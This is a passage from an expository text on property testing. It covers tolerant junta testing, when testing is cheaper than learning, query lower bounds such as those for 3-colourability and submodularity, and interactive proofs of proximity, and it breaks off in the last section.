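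The ordinary junta tester rejects as soon as it has found k + 1 relevant variables, so a few scattered exceptions are enough to make it reject a function that is nearly a k-junta. Suppose the bank's rule uses five of its 10,000 inputs, except that it gives the opposite decision on a scattered 0.5% of possible applications. The rule is within 1% of a 5-junta. But each of the auditor's 1,050 rounds has about a 1% chance of encountering an exception, so she will almost certainly find a sixth variable and reject.

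A tolerant tester has to measure how well the best k variables predict the output. This is easy if someone names the variables, so the auditor should ask the bank which five inputs it uses. Let D be the function's distance from the nearest junta on those variables. The calculation behind the ordinary tester shows that redrawing all the other variables changes the output with probability between D and 2D. To tell D = 1% from D = 5%, the auditor has to tell a rate of at most 2% from a rate of at least 5%, which takes about 400 pairs of queries.

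If the tester isn't told which k variables to check, there are too many possible sets to test one by one. Nadimpalli and Patel (2024), in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators*, use the same queries for every set. In the basic case of 2k variables, their tester queries a random string and every string that differs from it in at most about √k places. For each set of k variables, some of these strings match the random string on the whole set, and the tester uses them to estimate how lopsided the function's outputs are.

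The majority function outputs as many ones as zeros, but a typical string is about √k flips away from a change in the majority, so the function would usually look constant within a smaller neighbourhood. The number of queries is 2 to the power of about √k, with logarithmic factors in the exponent. Nadimpalli and Patel also proved a matching lower bound for testers that fix their queries in advance.

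Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025), in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, reduced the exponent to about k^(1/3) with an adaptive tester. A conjunction is a rule that outputs yes only if every condition in a given set holds. Learning one agnostically means finding a conjunction that makes almost as few mistakes as the best one, even when none fits the data perfectly.

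The two problems share a structure. The squared Fourier coefficients of a function add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities for drawing a random set of variables. If the function is close to a k-junta, some k variables contain most of the sets drawn. A conjunction learner likewise looks for a set of variables that fits as many positive examples as possible while fitting few negative ones. Chen and colleagues found a faster algorithm for conjunctions and adapted its ideas to juntas, without reducing one problem to the other.

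The logarithms in the exponents matter in practice. For k = 100, if each exponent contains a single factor of log₂ k, the fixed-query tester makes about 10^20 queries and the adaptive one about two billion. Ordinary junta testing takes on the order of 700 queries for constant ε.

### Quantum testers and what remains unknown

A quantum computer can draw a set of variables with these probabilities using one query to the function, and no classical algorithm can do the same with few queries. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this in *Efficient Non-Adaptive Quantum Algorithms for Tolerant Junta Testing* to test k-juntas tolerantly with order k log k queries, as long as ε₂ is more than four times ε₁. For any k variables, the share of drawn sets not contained in them gives the function's distance from the nearest junta on those variables, to within a factor of four. The same draws can be used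 for every choice of k variables. The algorithm makes few queries but still takes time exponential in k.

The number of queries an adaptive classical tester needs is largely unknown. In *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*, Tal and Yuan (2026) proved the newest lower bound, k^(c·log k) for some constant c > 0. It applies when both distances are close to 50%. For k = 100, for example, a tester might have to distinguish functions that agree with some k-junta on 51% of inputs from functions that agree with every k-junta on at most 50.005%. A quantum tester can do this with only polynomially many queries in k.

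The proof hides a junta in noise. For each setting of k secret variables, the outputs are random, except that all codewords of an error-correcting code get the same random bit. Codewords are far apart, so comparing the outputs on nearby strings reveals only noise. For more ordinary thresholds, such as 1% and 49%, nobody has ruled out a classical tester with polynomially many queries.

### Choosing ε₁ and ε₂

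The lower threshold should be the highest error rate at which the buyer would still want the dataset to pass, plus the errors added by the check itself. If the company's expert wrongly marks 1% of correct labels as mistakes, a dataset with 1% wrong labels looks as if it had 2%, and the test with 181 labels rejects it 30% of the time. The upper threshold should be the lowest error rate at which passing the dataset would do real damage. The test guarantees nothing for rates in between. For example, a dataset with 3% wrong labels passes the same test 37% of the time if the expert makes no mistakes.

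It is tempting to close this gap by moving the thresholds together. With ε₂ fixed at 5% and both errors at 5%, the expert would have to check roughly this many labels:

| Tolerated error rate (ε₁) | Labels to check |
|---|---|
| 1% | 181 |
| 2% | 400 |
| 3% | 1,000 |
| 4% | 4,600 |
| 4.9% | 510,000 |

Halving a narrow gap between ε₁ and ε₂ takes about four times as many checks. If the company has to raise ε₁ to 2% because the expert makes mistakes, it can bring the number of checks back down from 400 to about 130 by raising ε₂ to 8%. But then a dataset with 6% wrong labels may pass.

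## Whether testing is cheaper than learning the object

A tester returns only a verdict. A function that passes the BLR test is probably close to some linear function, but the test doesn't reveal which one. A learning algorithm, given examples of a function f from a known class, returns a specific function h, called a hypothesis, that probably differs from f on only a small share of inputs. Anyone with the resources to learn f this way can also test it.

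### Testing by learning

Goldreich and colleagues gave the following recipe for testing whether f belongs to a class:

1. Run a learner for the class with its accuracy set to ε/2. Reject if it returns nothing.
2. Compare its hypothesis h with f on fresh random inputs.
3. Accept if they disagree on less than 3ε/4 of these inputs, and otherwise reject.

If f is in the class, h is probably within ε/2 of f and passes the comparison. If f is ε-far from the class, the learner's guarantee no longer applies, but any h it returns is still in the class. That h therefore differs from f on at least a fraction ε of inputs, and the comparison will probably reveal the difference.

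The comparison takes order 1/ε inputs. For example, if the learner is accurate to 1% and ε is 5%, this is the same problem as the expert's check of photograph labels, so it is enough to test 181 inputs and accept if there are at most four disagreements. The inputs must be fresh because the learner chose h to fit the old ones.

Testing therefore needs at most about 1/ε more queries than learning, as long as the learner is proper, meaning that it always returns a member of the class. Without this condition, the test can accept functions it should reject. For example, the function x₁x₂ is 1/4-far from linear, but a learner that may return any quadratic polynomial can reproduce it exactly, so the comparison would find no disagreement.

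### How large the gap can be

Testing can take far fewer queries or samples than learning. The table uses ε = 25% for distributions and ε = 1% for everything else. The figures for learning in the last three rows and for testing a distribution leave out constant factors.

| Object | Cost to learn | Cost to test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function of n bits | n | order 1/ε | n = 10,000: 10,000 against 303 |
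| k-junta on n bits | order (2^k + k log n)/ε random examples | order k log k + k/ε queries | k = 20, n = 10,000: 105 million against 6,100 |
| Distribution on N items | order N/ε² | order √N/ε² | N = 1,000,000: 16 million against 16,000 |
| Rule that approves everyone who answers yes to question 1 | order 2^n | order 1/ε | n = 100: about 10^30 against 299 |

The last row is an example from Goldreich and colleagues. The rule may accept or refuse anyone who answers no to question 1, so a learner must find out an enormous number of unrelated decisions. The tester ignores those decisions and looks for a refused applicant who answered yes.

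To learn a linear function, a learner needs n values because each value gives one equation for n unknown bits. Allowing an approximate answer doesn't reduce this number, since any two distinct linear functions differ on half of all inputs. The 303 queries in the table give only 202 independent equations, because the third value in each BLR test should follow from the other two. After a function with 10,000-bit inputs passes, about 2^9,798 linear functions still fit everything the tester has read. Self-correction can compute the right function's value at any single input, but only while the original program is available to query.

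### When testing is the harder task

A learner has an advantage over a tester because it only has to work when the object belongs to the class. Goldreich and colleagues show how large this advantage can be for sources that toss the same biased coin n times. A learner only has to estimate the coin's bias. A tester must also reject other sources, such as one that draws uniformly from a secret half of all sequences. By the birthday argument, telling that source from a fair coin takes about 10^15 draws for n = 100.

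Testing by learning doesn't help with distributions because its second step, checking the learned hypothesis, no longer takes just a few samples. Two functions can be compared one input at a time, but comparing a source of samples with a hypothesis is itself a distribution test.

Testing can also be harder than learning when the learner may answer from a larger class. One example is the class of rules with three alternatives, such as "A and B, or C and D, or E". Deciding whether any rule of this form fits a list of t labelled examples is NP-complete, so a fast method would also solve a huge range of problems believed to be intractable. A fast tester would provide such a method if we gave it random examples from the list and set ε to 1/(2t). If no rule fits the whole list, every rule gets at least 1/t of the examples wrong, which is more than ε, so the tester must reject.

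A fast learner nevertheless exists. Every rule with three alternatives can be rewritten as a list of requirements of the form "A or C or E", all of which must hold. The learner returns such a list without checking whether it can be turned back into three alternatives. Testers need only a modest number of examples, but computing time is the difficulty. The argument applies only to testers that make no queries and must work for every distribution of inputs.

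### When the tester gets only random examples

A tester for linear functions that can't choose its queries needs about n examples, as a learner does. The same is true of halfspaces, which are among the most common models in machine learning. A halfspace gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold.

*Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) proves that when examples come from an unknown distribution, testing for a halfspace takes on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples, the same as learning one. With n = 100 inputs and ε = 1%, that is about 10,000 examples before constant factors. The simplest tester, which accepts if some halfspace fits all the examples, is optimal up to a constant factor.

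That simple tester can need more than n + 1 examples before it can reject anything, because any labeling of n + 1 points in general position fits some halfspace. Another tester might need fewer examples by rejecting on statistical evidence instead of proof. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues use examples that each consist of n random bits and a short code. A secret list of n weights turns the random bits into a number, and the code stores that number, rounded down, plus or minus 1.

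In one family of examples, the plus or minus is the label, so a halfspace with the secret weights can recover it by subtracting the number from the code. In the other family, the plus or minus is unrelated to the label, so the labels are noise. But m examples give only m equations for the n weights. If m is much smaller than n, a slightly different list of weights almost always makes the noise look like correct labels, so no tester can tell the families apart. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro came up with this construction.

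The number of examples needed to learn a class depends mainly on its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) shows that for many classes, including decision trees and unions of intervals, testing from random examples takes almost as many examples as learning. A function in the class may fit even random labels if the examples come from fewer than d points, but random labels on many more points are far from every function in the class. The tester therefore has to tell whether the examples come from few points or many, which takes on the order of d/log d examples.

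Juntas and monotone functions are exceptions. *Testing Properties of Edge Distributions* (2026) traces both to the birthday paradox. Two examples that agree on k variables but have different outputs prove that the function doesn't depend on those variables alone, and such pairs can appear after about √(2^k) examples. For k = 20, Beretta and colleagues' formula gives 1.2 million examples for testing, compared with 105 million for learning the rule.

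### When the input distribution is unknown

A distribution-free tester must work when distance is measured under any distribution, which it knows only through samples. Allowing it to make queries as well doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues, in their work on testers that may abstain, collect the known query costs. Leaving out constants, logarithms and, in most entries, the dependence on ε, they are:

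| Property | Uniform inputs | Unknown distribution |
|---|---|---|
| k-junta | k | polynomial in k |
| Conjunction | 1/ε | n^(1/3) |
| Decision list | 1/ε | at least √n |
| Monotone function | √n | exponential in n |

A decision list checks conditions in order and returns the output attached to the first one that holds. The tester may query any input, but only the samples show which inputs matter. If real applications are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, a rule can violate the property on them and satisfy it on almost all the others.

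### Learning the structure without the names

Testing by learning would make the number of queries depend on n whenever the learner has to find out which variables matter. Diakonikolas and others avoided this dependence with a method called testing by implicit learning. *Something for (Almost) Nothing* (Blais and Rubinfeld, 2015) illustrates the method with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question or the final output. The tester learns the shape of the tree but not which question belongs at each point.

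Like Blais's junta tester, this tester first splits the variables at random into enough blocks that each probably contains at most one important variable, then looks for the blocks that affect the output. For a random input a, it works out the value of the important variable in each of these blocks, without learning which variable that is. These values, together with f(a), form one labelled example for a much smaller function. After collecting enough examples, it checks whether a small tree fits them.

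Bshouty and Haddad use self-correction to read the value of a hidden variable without identifying it. For each important block, the tester keeps an input on which flipping the whole block changes the output. It holds that input fixed outside the block and varies only the bits inside. The output then nearly always equals the hidden variable or its opposite, so self-correction on the block gives the variable's value in the input a.

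The best bound that Blais and Rubinfeld report for trees of size s is on the order of s/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors. With s = 15 and ε = 5%, that is 6,000 queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, whether the function has 100 inputs or 10 million. The computing time can still be exponential in the size of the tree.

### Testing what a learner assumes

Some learners are guaranteed to work only for certain input distributions. This is common among agnostic learners, which don't need a perfect fit. Fast agnostic learners for halfspaces exist if the inputs are uniform bits or follow a normal distribution, but nobody knows a fast one for arbitrary inputs. Checking the assumption directly is impractical for uniform bits, because a uniformity test needs about √N samples, which is 2^(n/2) for n bits. It is impossible for a normal distribution if closeness is measured in total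 variation.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed testing only what the learner needs. Their approach, now known as testable learning, pairs a learner with a tester that must meet two conditions:

- if the inputs satisfy the assumption, the tester probably accepts;
- whatever the inputs are, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner returns a worse hypothesis than promised.

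The tester may accept inputs that violate the assumption if the learner still works on them. For halfspaces, the tester compares the averages of products of a few coordinates with those of a normal distribution. The learner fits a polynomial to the labels, and Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that this works if the averages match. Later work reduced the running time to about n^(1/ε²), roughly that of the learner alone. At ε = 10%, the exponent is 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, so neither algorithm is practical at that accuracy.

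The added test can also take longer than the learning. Agnostic learning of monotone functions on uniformly random bits takes time exponential in about √n, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that adding any valid test makes the time exponential in n.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies a type of test that underlies this approach. It looks only for differences from the assumed distribution that some function in a chosen class can detect. For a class of VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² samples are enough. Monotone functions have a very large VC dimension, because they can take any values on the strings with exactly n/2 ones. Bun and colleagues also use such tests to check hypotheses supplied by an untrusted prover, and to build testable proper learners that may query labels, for halfspaces and decision trees.

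Testers can check their own assumptions in the same way. Testing by learning rejects ε-far functions under every input distribution, because it compares h with f on the actual inputs. It needs the assumption only to accept functions with the property, since the learner may fail on unexpected inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore run the test several times on the actual inputs and several times on uniform inputs that the tester draws itself. The tester gives its verdict if the two acceptance rates are similar and abstains otherwise. A function with the property passes on uniform inputs, so if it fails on the actual ones, the tester abstains instead of rejecting it.

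This helps little with monotone functions, but it brings the number of queries needed for conjunctions and decision lists back to about 1/ε. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) proposes the same standard for algorithms in general: they may stop without an answer only when their assumptions fail, and any answer they give must be correct.

### Ruling out a model before training

Ron (2008), in *Property Testing*, recommends testing as a quick first step in choosing which class of functions to learn. Suppose a bank has a slow program that turns 10,000 yes-or-no answers into a credit score. The bank wants to replace the program with a scorecard, which adds a fixed number of points for each yes to a starting value. A scorecard has 10,001 unknown numbers, so fitting one takes at least 10,001 scores from the program.

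The bank can first try a test similar to BLR. It makes up two random applications and, for each question, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap their answers. A scorecard would give the two new applications the same combined score as the original two. If some scorecard matched the program on at least 95% of possible applications, each of the program's four scores would differ from the scorecard's with probability at most 5%, so the program's combined score would change in at most 20% of trials on average.

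The bank tries 50 swaps, which takes 200 queries, and rules out scorecards if 16 or more swaps change the total. If a scorecard with a 95% match exists, the bank wrongly rules it out at most 3.1% of the time. If half of all swaps change the total, the bank rules out scorecards with probability above 99%. If errors of half a point don't matter, the bank should count only changes of more than two points.

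This test is safe for choosing a model because it tolerates a slightly wrong scorecard. Passing the swap test doesn't prove that a scorecard fits, but the bank will find out whether it does by comparing the trained scorecard with the program on fresh applications. The 95% refers to uniformly random applications, and a scorecard that fails on those might still work for real applicants.

The bank could make up applications, but a hospital can't make up patients and ask whether they have a disease. In *Active Property Testing*, Balcan, Blais and colleagues therefore let the tester request labels only for examples from a pool of real ones. Suppose a hospital wants to test whether a disease occurs only in d separate ranges of some blood value. The tester labels pairs of patients with nearly equal values and counts how often the labels differ. If the disease fits this pattern, they should rarely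 differ, because the label changes only at the ends of ranges, and d ranges have only 2d ends. The test needs order 1/ε⁴ labels for any d, while learning the ranges takes a number that grows with d. But at ε = 10%, 1/ε⁴ is 10,000 before constants, so a hospital that expects only a handful of ranges should learn them directly.

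## Proving that a property cannot be spot-checked

An auditor who can't find a way to test a property with few queries needs to know whether to keep looking. A lower bound answers this by establishing the minimum number of queries that any tester needs. Most lower bounds come from two methods, and the properties that need many queries have features an auditor can learn to recognise.

### The minimum for almost any property

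Testing nearly any property takes at least on the order of 1/ε queries. *A basic lower bound for property testing* (Fischer, 2024) proves this for every property that some objects have and others are far from having. Researchers had long taken the bound for granted, but Fischer knew of no earlier published proof that covered all such properties.

Suppose an object U is at distance α from the property, and let V be the nearest object that has it. U and V differ in αn places. Copying U's values into V at εn of these places gives an object at distance exactly ε from the property. It can't be further away, because undoing the εn changes gives V. It can't be closer, because then some object with the property would be closer to U than V is.

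If U and V differ in αn places, a tester that makes q queries reads each of them with probability at most q/(αn) on average. If we copy U's values into V at the εn of these places that the tester is least likely to read, it reads a changed place with probability at most qε/α. Otherwise it behaves exactly as it does on V. It must accept V with probability at least 2/3 and the altered object with probability at most 1/3, so qε/α is at least 1/3, and q is at least α/(3ε).

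For the clerk's invoices, α is 1, because every total could be wrong. At ε = 1%, the bound means that any check needs at least 34 queries, or 90 if both error probabilities are 5%. She uses 299, so a better check could cut her queries by at most about 70%. The bound doesn't apply to the property of having an even number of ones, because no long string is far from having it.

Many properties come close to this minimum when ε is small. For example, Bshouty and Haddad show that order 1/ε queries are enough to test for decision trees of a fixed size when ε is below a threshold that depends on the size of the tree but not on the number of variables.

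### Yao's method

To show that a property cannot be tested with q queries, one usually builds two random families of objects. Every object in the first has the property, and nearly every object in the second is far from it. If no procedure that makes q queries can tell the families apart, no tester with q queries exists.

Andrew Yao showed that it is enough to consider deterministic procedures. A randomised tester uses its coin tosses to pick one of many deterministic procedures. Averaged over the coin tosses, its probability of accepting a random good object exceeds its probability of accepting a random far one by at least 1/3. At least one of the deterministic procedures must therefore have a gap of 1/3 or more. If every deterministic procedure with q queries has a smaller gap, no randomised tester with q queries exists. If a share η of the supposedly far objects aren't far, the gap to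 rule out shrinks to 1/3 − η.

The lower bounds for monotone functions and for uniform login codes follow this pattern. A smaller example shows every step. Suppose a tester must check whether a string of n bits consists of two even-length palindromes, one after the other, such as 0110 followed by 101101. The tester doesn't know where the first palindrome ends.

A string in the good family is built by picking one of the n/2 possible splits at random, tossing coins for the first half of each palindrome, and mirroring them. In the second family, every bit is a coin toss. There are so few good strings that, for n = 1,000,000, fewer than one in 10^9000 of all strings can be turned into two palindromes by changing at most 10% of the bits. A string from the second family is therefore almost always 10%-far.

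In a good string, two queried bits are related only if they mirror each other, and any two positions mirror each other for at most one of the n/2 splits. With q queries there are fewer than q²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair matches the split is at most q²/n. Until a pair matches, every answer is an independent random bit in both families. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help, because the split can't be inferred from the answers so far. The tester's acceptance probabilities on the two families therefore differ by at most q²/n, and it needs about 580 queries for a string of a million bits.

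A tester given the split would need only 28 queries. It would compare 14 random positions with their mirror images, and in a 10%-far string at least a fifth of such comparisons fail. The extra queries are needed only because the split is unknown. *Some properties are not even partially testable* (2013) cites the two palindromes as an example that needs order √n queries, and shows that some other properties stay hard to test even with a hint like the split.

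### Turning a tester into a conversation

The second method derives lower bounds from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to solve a problem when each knows half of the input. *Property Testing Lower Bounds Via Communication Complexity* (Blais, Brody and Matulef, 2011) shows how to convert a tester into such an exchange. If the tester made too few queries, the two people could solve the problem with fewer bits than it requires, so no such tester can exist.

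The main example is testing whether a function is the sum, modulo 2, of exactly k of its n input bits. Raskhodnikova derives a lower bound on the number of queries from the set disjointness problem. Alice and Bob each have a set of k/2 numbers between 1 and n, and want to know whether their sets overlap. Even if they share random coin tosses, they must exchange on the order of k bits, as long as k is at most n/2.

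Alice writes down the function f that adds up the input bits at the positions in her set, and Bob does the same for his set to get g. Let h = f + g. A position that is in both sets appears twice in h and cancels. If Alice has {1, 2} and Bob has {2, 5}, for example, h is the sum of bits 1 and 5.

The function h is the sum of exactly k bits if the sets are disjoint, and of at most k − 2 bits if they overlap. Two different linear functions disagree on half of all inputs, so when the sets overlap, h is 1/2-far from every sum of exactly k bits. Alice and Bob could therefore use a tester for this property to determine whether their sets overlap.

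Neither Alice nor Bob knows h, but they can run the tester together, using their shared coin tosses as its randomness. Whenever the tester queries h at an input x, Alice sends f(x), Bob sends g(x), and both add the two bits to get h(x). A tester that makes q queries gives them an answer after they exchange 2q bits. Since they need on the order of k bits, q must also be at least of order k. The argument holds for adaptive testers with two-sided error, and it confirmed a conjecture of Goldreich's. Sağlam later proved a bound of order k log k, which matches the best known tester.

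The BLR test needs only 303 queries to test linearity at ε = 1%, but checking that a linear function uses exactly 5,000 of its inputs takes thousands of queries, because the answer depends on every one of those 5,000 inputs.

*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) gives a general method for proving lower bounds on the number of queries. If a communication problem needs c bits, and answering one query takes d bits of communication, the tester needs at least c/d queries.

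### When every small part looks fine

For some properties, a tester has to read a fixed share of the object. In *A Lower Bound for Testing 3-Colorability in Bounded-degree Graphs*, Bogdanov, Obata and Trevisan proved this for 3-colourability in sparse graphs.

A tester with one-sided error can reject only after seeing a part of the graph that isn't 3-colourable. A random graph with enough edges at each vertex is nearly 1/3-far from 3-colourable, which is as far as any graph can be, but every small part of it is 3-colourable.

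Suppose some small set of vertices in a sparse random graph can't be coloured with three colours, and take the smallest such set. Each of its vertices must have at least three neighbours in the set. If a vertex had fewer, we could colour the others and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has. A set of s vertices would thus contain at least 3s/2 edges, but small parts of such a graph are almost never that dense. A one-sided tester can reject only when the part it has read can't be coloured, so it must accept until it has read a constant share of the graph.

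A tester with two-sided error might still detect a statistical difference. To rule that out, Bogdanov and colleagues used Yao's method on systems of equations modulo 2, each with three variables, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. They fixed the left-hand sides so that any small set of equations is independent, meaning that no left-hand side in the set is a sum of others in it. In the good family, a secret assignment of the variables determines the right-hand sides, so all the equations hold. In the far family, the right-hand sides are chosen by coin tosses.

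Linearly independent equations can have any combination of right-hand sides, and the same number of assignments produces each combination. So if a tester reads only a small share of the equations, their right-hand sides are uniformly random in both families. But systems in the second family are far from solvable. With a million variables and two million equations, a given assignment breaks about half of the equations. The chance that it breaks fewer than 10% is so small that almost surely none of the 2^1,000,000 assignments does.

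The last step converts the equations into a graph. Solvable systems become 3-colourable graphs, and systems far from solvable become graphs far from 3-colourable. Looking up an edge takes a constant number of queries to the equations. A tester for 3-colourability that reads a vanishing share of the graph would then also work for the equations.

Many other bounds come from conversions like this one. *Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity in the Unidirectional Bounded-Degree Model* (2026) converts 3-colourability into the question of whether a directed graph is nearly free of cycles, so tolerant testing of acyclicity also takes order n queries. *Unbounded-width CSPs are Untestable in a Sublinear Number of Queries* (Fei, 2025) uses another conversion to prove the linear bound on constraint problems, which covers all those known to be NP-hard. Quantum computers don't help with testing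 3-colourability, according to *Quantum property testing in sparse directed graphs* (2024).

Some of these problems are easy to solve once the whole input has been read. Ordinary elimination, for example, quickly decides whether the system of equations has a solution. A polynomial-time algorithm can also tell 3-colourable graphs from graphs that are 1/5-far from 3-colourable, although a one-sided tester must still read a constant fraction of the graph. It is still unknown how far a graph must be from 3-colourable before a two-sided tester can read less than that.

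### When the proof is short but hard to find

*Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test* (Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova, 2005) showed that testing for a property can require reading many entries, even when a few entries are enough to prove that an object lacks it.

Suppose a configuration file has n yes-or-no settings, and a public rulebook lists the combinations that are allowed. Each rule involves at most three settings. Every invalid file breaks some rule, so reading the right three settings is enough to prove it invalid. But for some rulebooks, a tester needs on the order of n queries to find a broken rule, even if the file is far from valid. If each rule involves only two settings, on the order of √n queries are always enough.

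The hard rulebooks start from random rules that each require the sum of a fixed number of settings to be even. A later step splits these into rules with three settings. The bad file obeys every rule except one, chosen at random, but it is still far from valid. Any change that repairs the broken rule violates others that share a setting with it, and repairing those violates still more. The file becomes valid only after a constant fraction of its settings has changed.

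Checking the rules one at a time would take on the order of n queries. Adding rules together would save queries if enough settings cancelled out. For example, if a + b + c and c + d + e must both be even, then a + b + d + e must be even too, so reading four settings checks both rules at once. If the sum of a thousand rules contained only ten settings, the tester could check all thousand with ten queries. But in a random rulebook, the sum of any large set of rules still contains a constant share of all the settings.

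Ben-Sasson and colleagues also proved that, for properties defined by linear equations, no tester can do better than this kind of check. Any tester for such a property, even an adaptive one with two-sided error, can be replaced by one that fixes its queries in advance, never rejects a good object and makes no more queries. The replacement's two error probabilities have the same sum as the original's.

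The BLR test also checks rules that each involve three entries, but most of those rules follow from the others. A function on n bits has 2^n entries and many more rules than that. If the function is ε-far from linear, it breaks at least a fraction ε of the rules. In the hard rulebooks, no rule follows from the others, so a file can break one rule and obey all the rest.

Before relying on a spot-check of rules, an auditor should therefore ask how few rules a seriously faulty object could break. The theorem doesn't show that a real rulebook can't be spot-checked, because with the constants in the proof, the share of the file that must be read is below 10^−26, which is less than one setting in any file that exists. Ben-Sasson and colleagues did not try to improve these constants.

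### Submodularity

For years nobody knew whether submodularity could be spot-checked. Suppose sensors could go in any of n places, and f(S) measures how much information sensors at the places in S would collect. The function is submodular if a new sensor never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. Economists use the same condition to describe buyers who value each additional item less the more they already have.

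One can check the condition on four values at a time. For any set S and two further sensors i and j, it requires that

f(S + i) + f(S + j) ≥ f(S) + f(S + i + j).

The four sets form a square, and the left side of the inequality minus the right side is the square's slack. A function is submodular exactly when no square has negative slack, so four queries are always enough to prove that a function isn't submodular.

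Seshadhri and Vondrák analysed the obvious tester, which checks random squares. For constant ε, it needs at most 2 to the power of order √n·log n queries, which is far fewer than the function's 2^n values but still impractical for large n. They asked whether a polynomial number of queries could be enough, and the best lower bound, n²/log n, left that possible. In November 2026, Palit and Yoshida proved in *Submodularity Is Barely Testable* that it is not enough, because for any ε below 10^−8 and large enough n, every tester needs at least 2^(√n/5) queries. They used GPT-6 Astra to help find a construction and wrote the proofs themselves.

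The formula gives four queries for 100 sensors, about a million for 10,000, and about a trillion for 40,000. At ε = 10^−8, Fischer's bound already requires about eight million queries, because some functions are at least 1/4-far from submodular. The new bound exceeds that only for more than about 13,000 sensors. It does not apply to a tester with ε = 1%, which has an easier task.

### Hiding violations behind random addresses

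Palit and Yoshida used Yao's method. Their functions have two special sensors, and the other sensors form two halves, A and B. Let X be the set of sensors chosen from A and Y the set chosen from B. For each X and Y, adding neither, either or both of the special sensors gives the four corners of one square.

The construction assigns X and Y each a 2m-bit address, where m is about √(n/2). If the two addresses differ, the square has nonnegative slack in both families. If they match, the slack is 1/2^n in the good family and −1/2^n in the far one. To tell the families apart, a tester must find an X and a Y with the same address.

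Half of each address is easy to calculate because it only records whether the set, X or Y, contains an odd or even number of sensors from each of m blocks. The other half is a random label, which the tester can learn about only by querying the function at that set. The calculated half of X's address has to match Y's label, and the calculated half of Y's address has to match X's label. A tester that has learned Y's label can easily choose an X whose calculated half matches it, but X's label then matches the calculated half of Y's address with probability only 1/2^m.

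With q queries, the tester finds two identical addresses with probability at most q²/2^m. For n = 20,002, m is 100, and a tester making a trillion queries finds such a pair with probability below one in a million.

The rest of the construction prevents the tester from identifying the family from any single answer. If the values were whole numbers plus or minus 1/2^n, a single query could reveal the sign. Each address therefore has its own random fraction, which the function adds to some of its values. The tester can detect the tiny shift only by comparing two values that contain the same fraction, which again requires two identical addresses. Further terms ensure that no other square has negative slack.

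It remains to show that the second family is far from submodular, although only about one in 2^(2m) of the special squares has negative slack. Repairing such a square requires changing the function at one of its corners, but the functions are built so that each change creates new violations nearby, which force further changes. In an earlier example by Seshadhri and Vondrák, one violated square forces on the order of 2^(n/2) changes. Because the violations in the new construction lie at random places, the changes they force don't overlap too much, and together they cover at least one in 10^8 of all values.

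### Far in number, close in size

These far functions are still close to submodular in value. If we build a good and a far function from the same random choices, they agree on three quarters of all sets and differ by exactly 2/2^n on the rest. With 100 sensors, the difference would be about 10^−30, too small to notice when using the function to place sensors.

The result is so strong because distance here counts how many values change, however small each change is. If distance instead measures the size of the changes, submodularity becomes easy to test. Palit and Yoshida report that Blais and Bommireddi had already found such testers for functions with values between 0 and 1, using a number of queries that doesn't depend on n.

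Rounding may help too, because the hard functions need very many different values. If the values are whole numbers from 0 to k, and k is extremely small compared with n, polynomially many queries are enough for constant ε. Nobody knows how large k must be before testing becomes hard.

An auditor who finds a discouraging lower bound should look at the hard objects in its proof. If they are harmless, a different measure of distance may lead to a practical test.

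### What the bounds assume

The query bounds in this section limit only how much of the object a tester reads, not its computing time. They don't assume that any problem is hard to solve, which Fei calls an advantage over NP-hardness results.

These lower bounds therefore still hold even though an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis said that 3SAT takes exponential time. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention a weaker bound for 3-colourability that assumes 3SAT needs circuits of nearly exponential size. Faster algorithms could threaten that assumption, but the paper's main theorem doesn't use it.

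Pseudorandom functions provide a property that no efficient tester can check. A pseudorandom function is a fast program with a secret key, and no efficient procedure can tell its outputs from coin tosses, even if the procedure chooses the inputs. Suppose the property is that a function with one-bit outputs comes from this program with some 256-bit key. A truly random function on long inputs is almost certainly far from all 2^256 functions with this property. An efficient tester would therefore distinguish the two by accepting the program and rejecting the random function, which pseudorandomness rules out.

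The obstacle here is computation, not the number of queries. The chance that a random function agrees with at least one of the 2^256 keys on 261 inputs is at most 1 in 32, so 261 queries would be enough for a tester that could try every key, but no computer could finish that search.

This result depends on the assumption that pseudorandom functions exist, which nobody has proved. It would fail if P equalled NP, because a tester could then find the key quickly. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't show that P equals NP, since an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be much too slow. If the assumption holds, a supplier could build the bank's login codes from such a function. The codes would pass every efficient test of uniformity, but anyone with the key could predict all of them.

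## Spot-checking with help from an untrusted prover

The lower bounds for testing assume that the tester works alone. On a string of a million bits, testing whether it consists of two palindromes takes at least about 580 queries, but only 28 if the tester knows where the first palindrome ends. Someone who has read the whole string could tell the tester where that is. The tester doesn't have to trust them, because if the string is 10%-far from every string made of two palindromes, the tester will probably reject it with the same 28 queries, wherever they say the split is.

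Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld introduced proofs of this kind in 2004, and Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), in *Interactive proofs of proximity*, developed the general theory. A verifier, who reads only a few places of the object, exchanges messages with a prover, who may have read all of it. Goldreich (2026), in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, states the two conditions:

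- if the object has the property, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3;
- if the object is ε-far from the property, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does.

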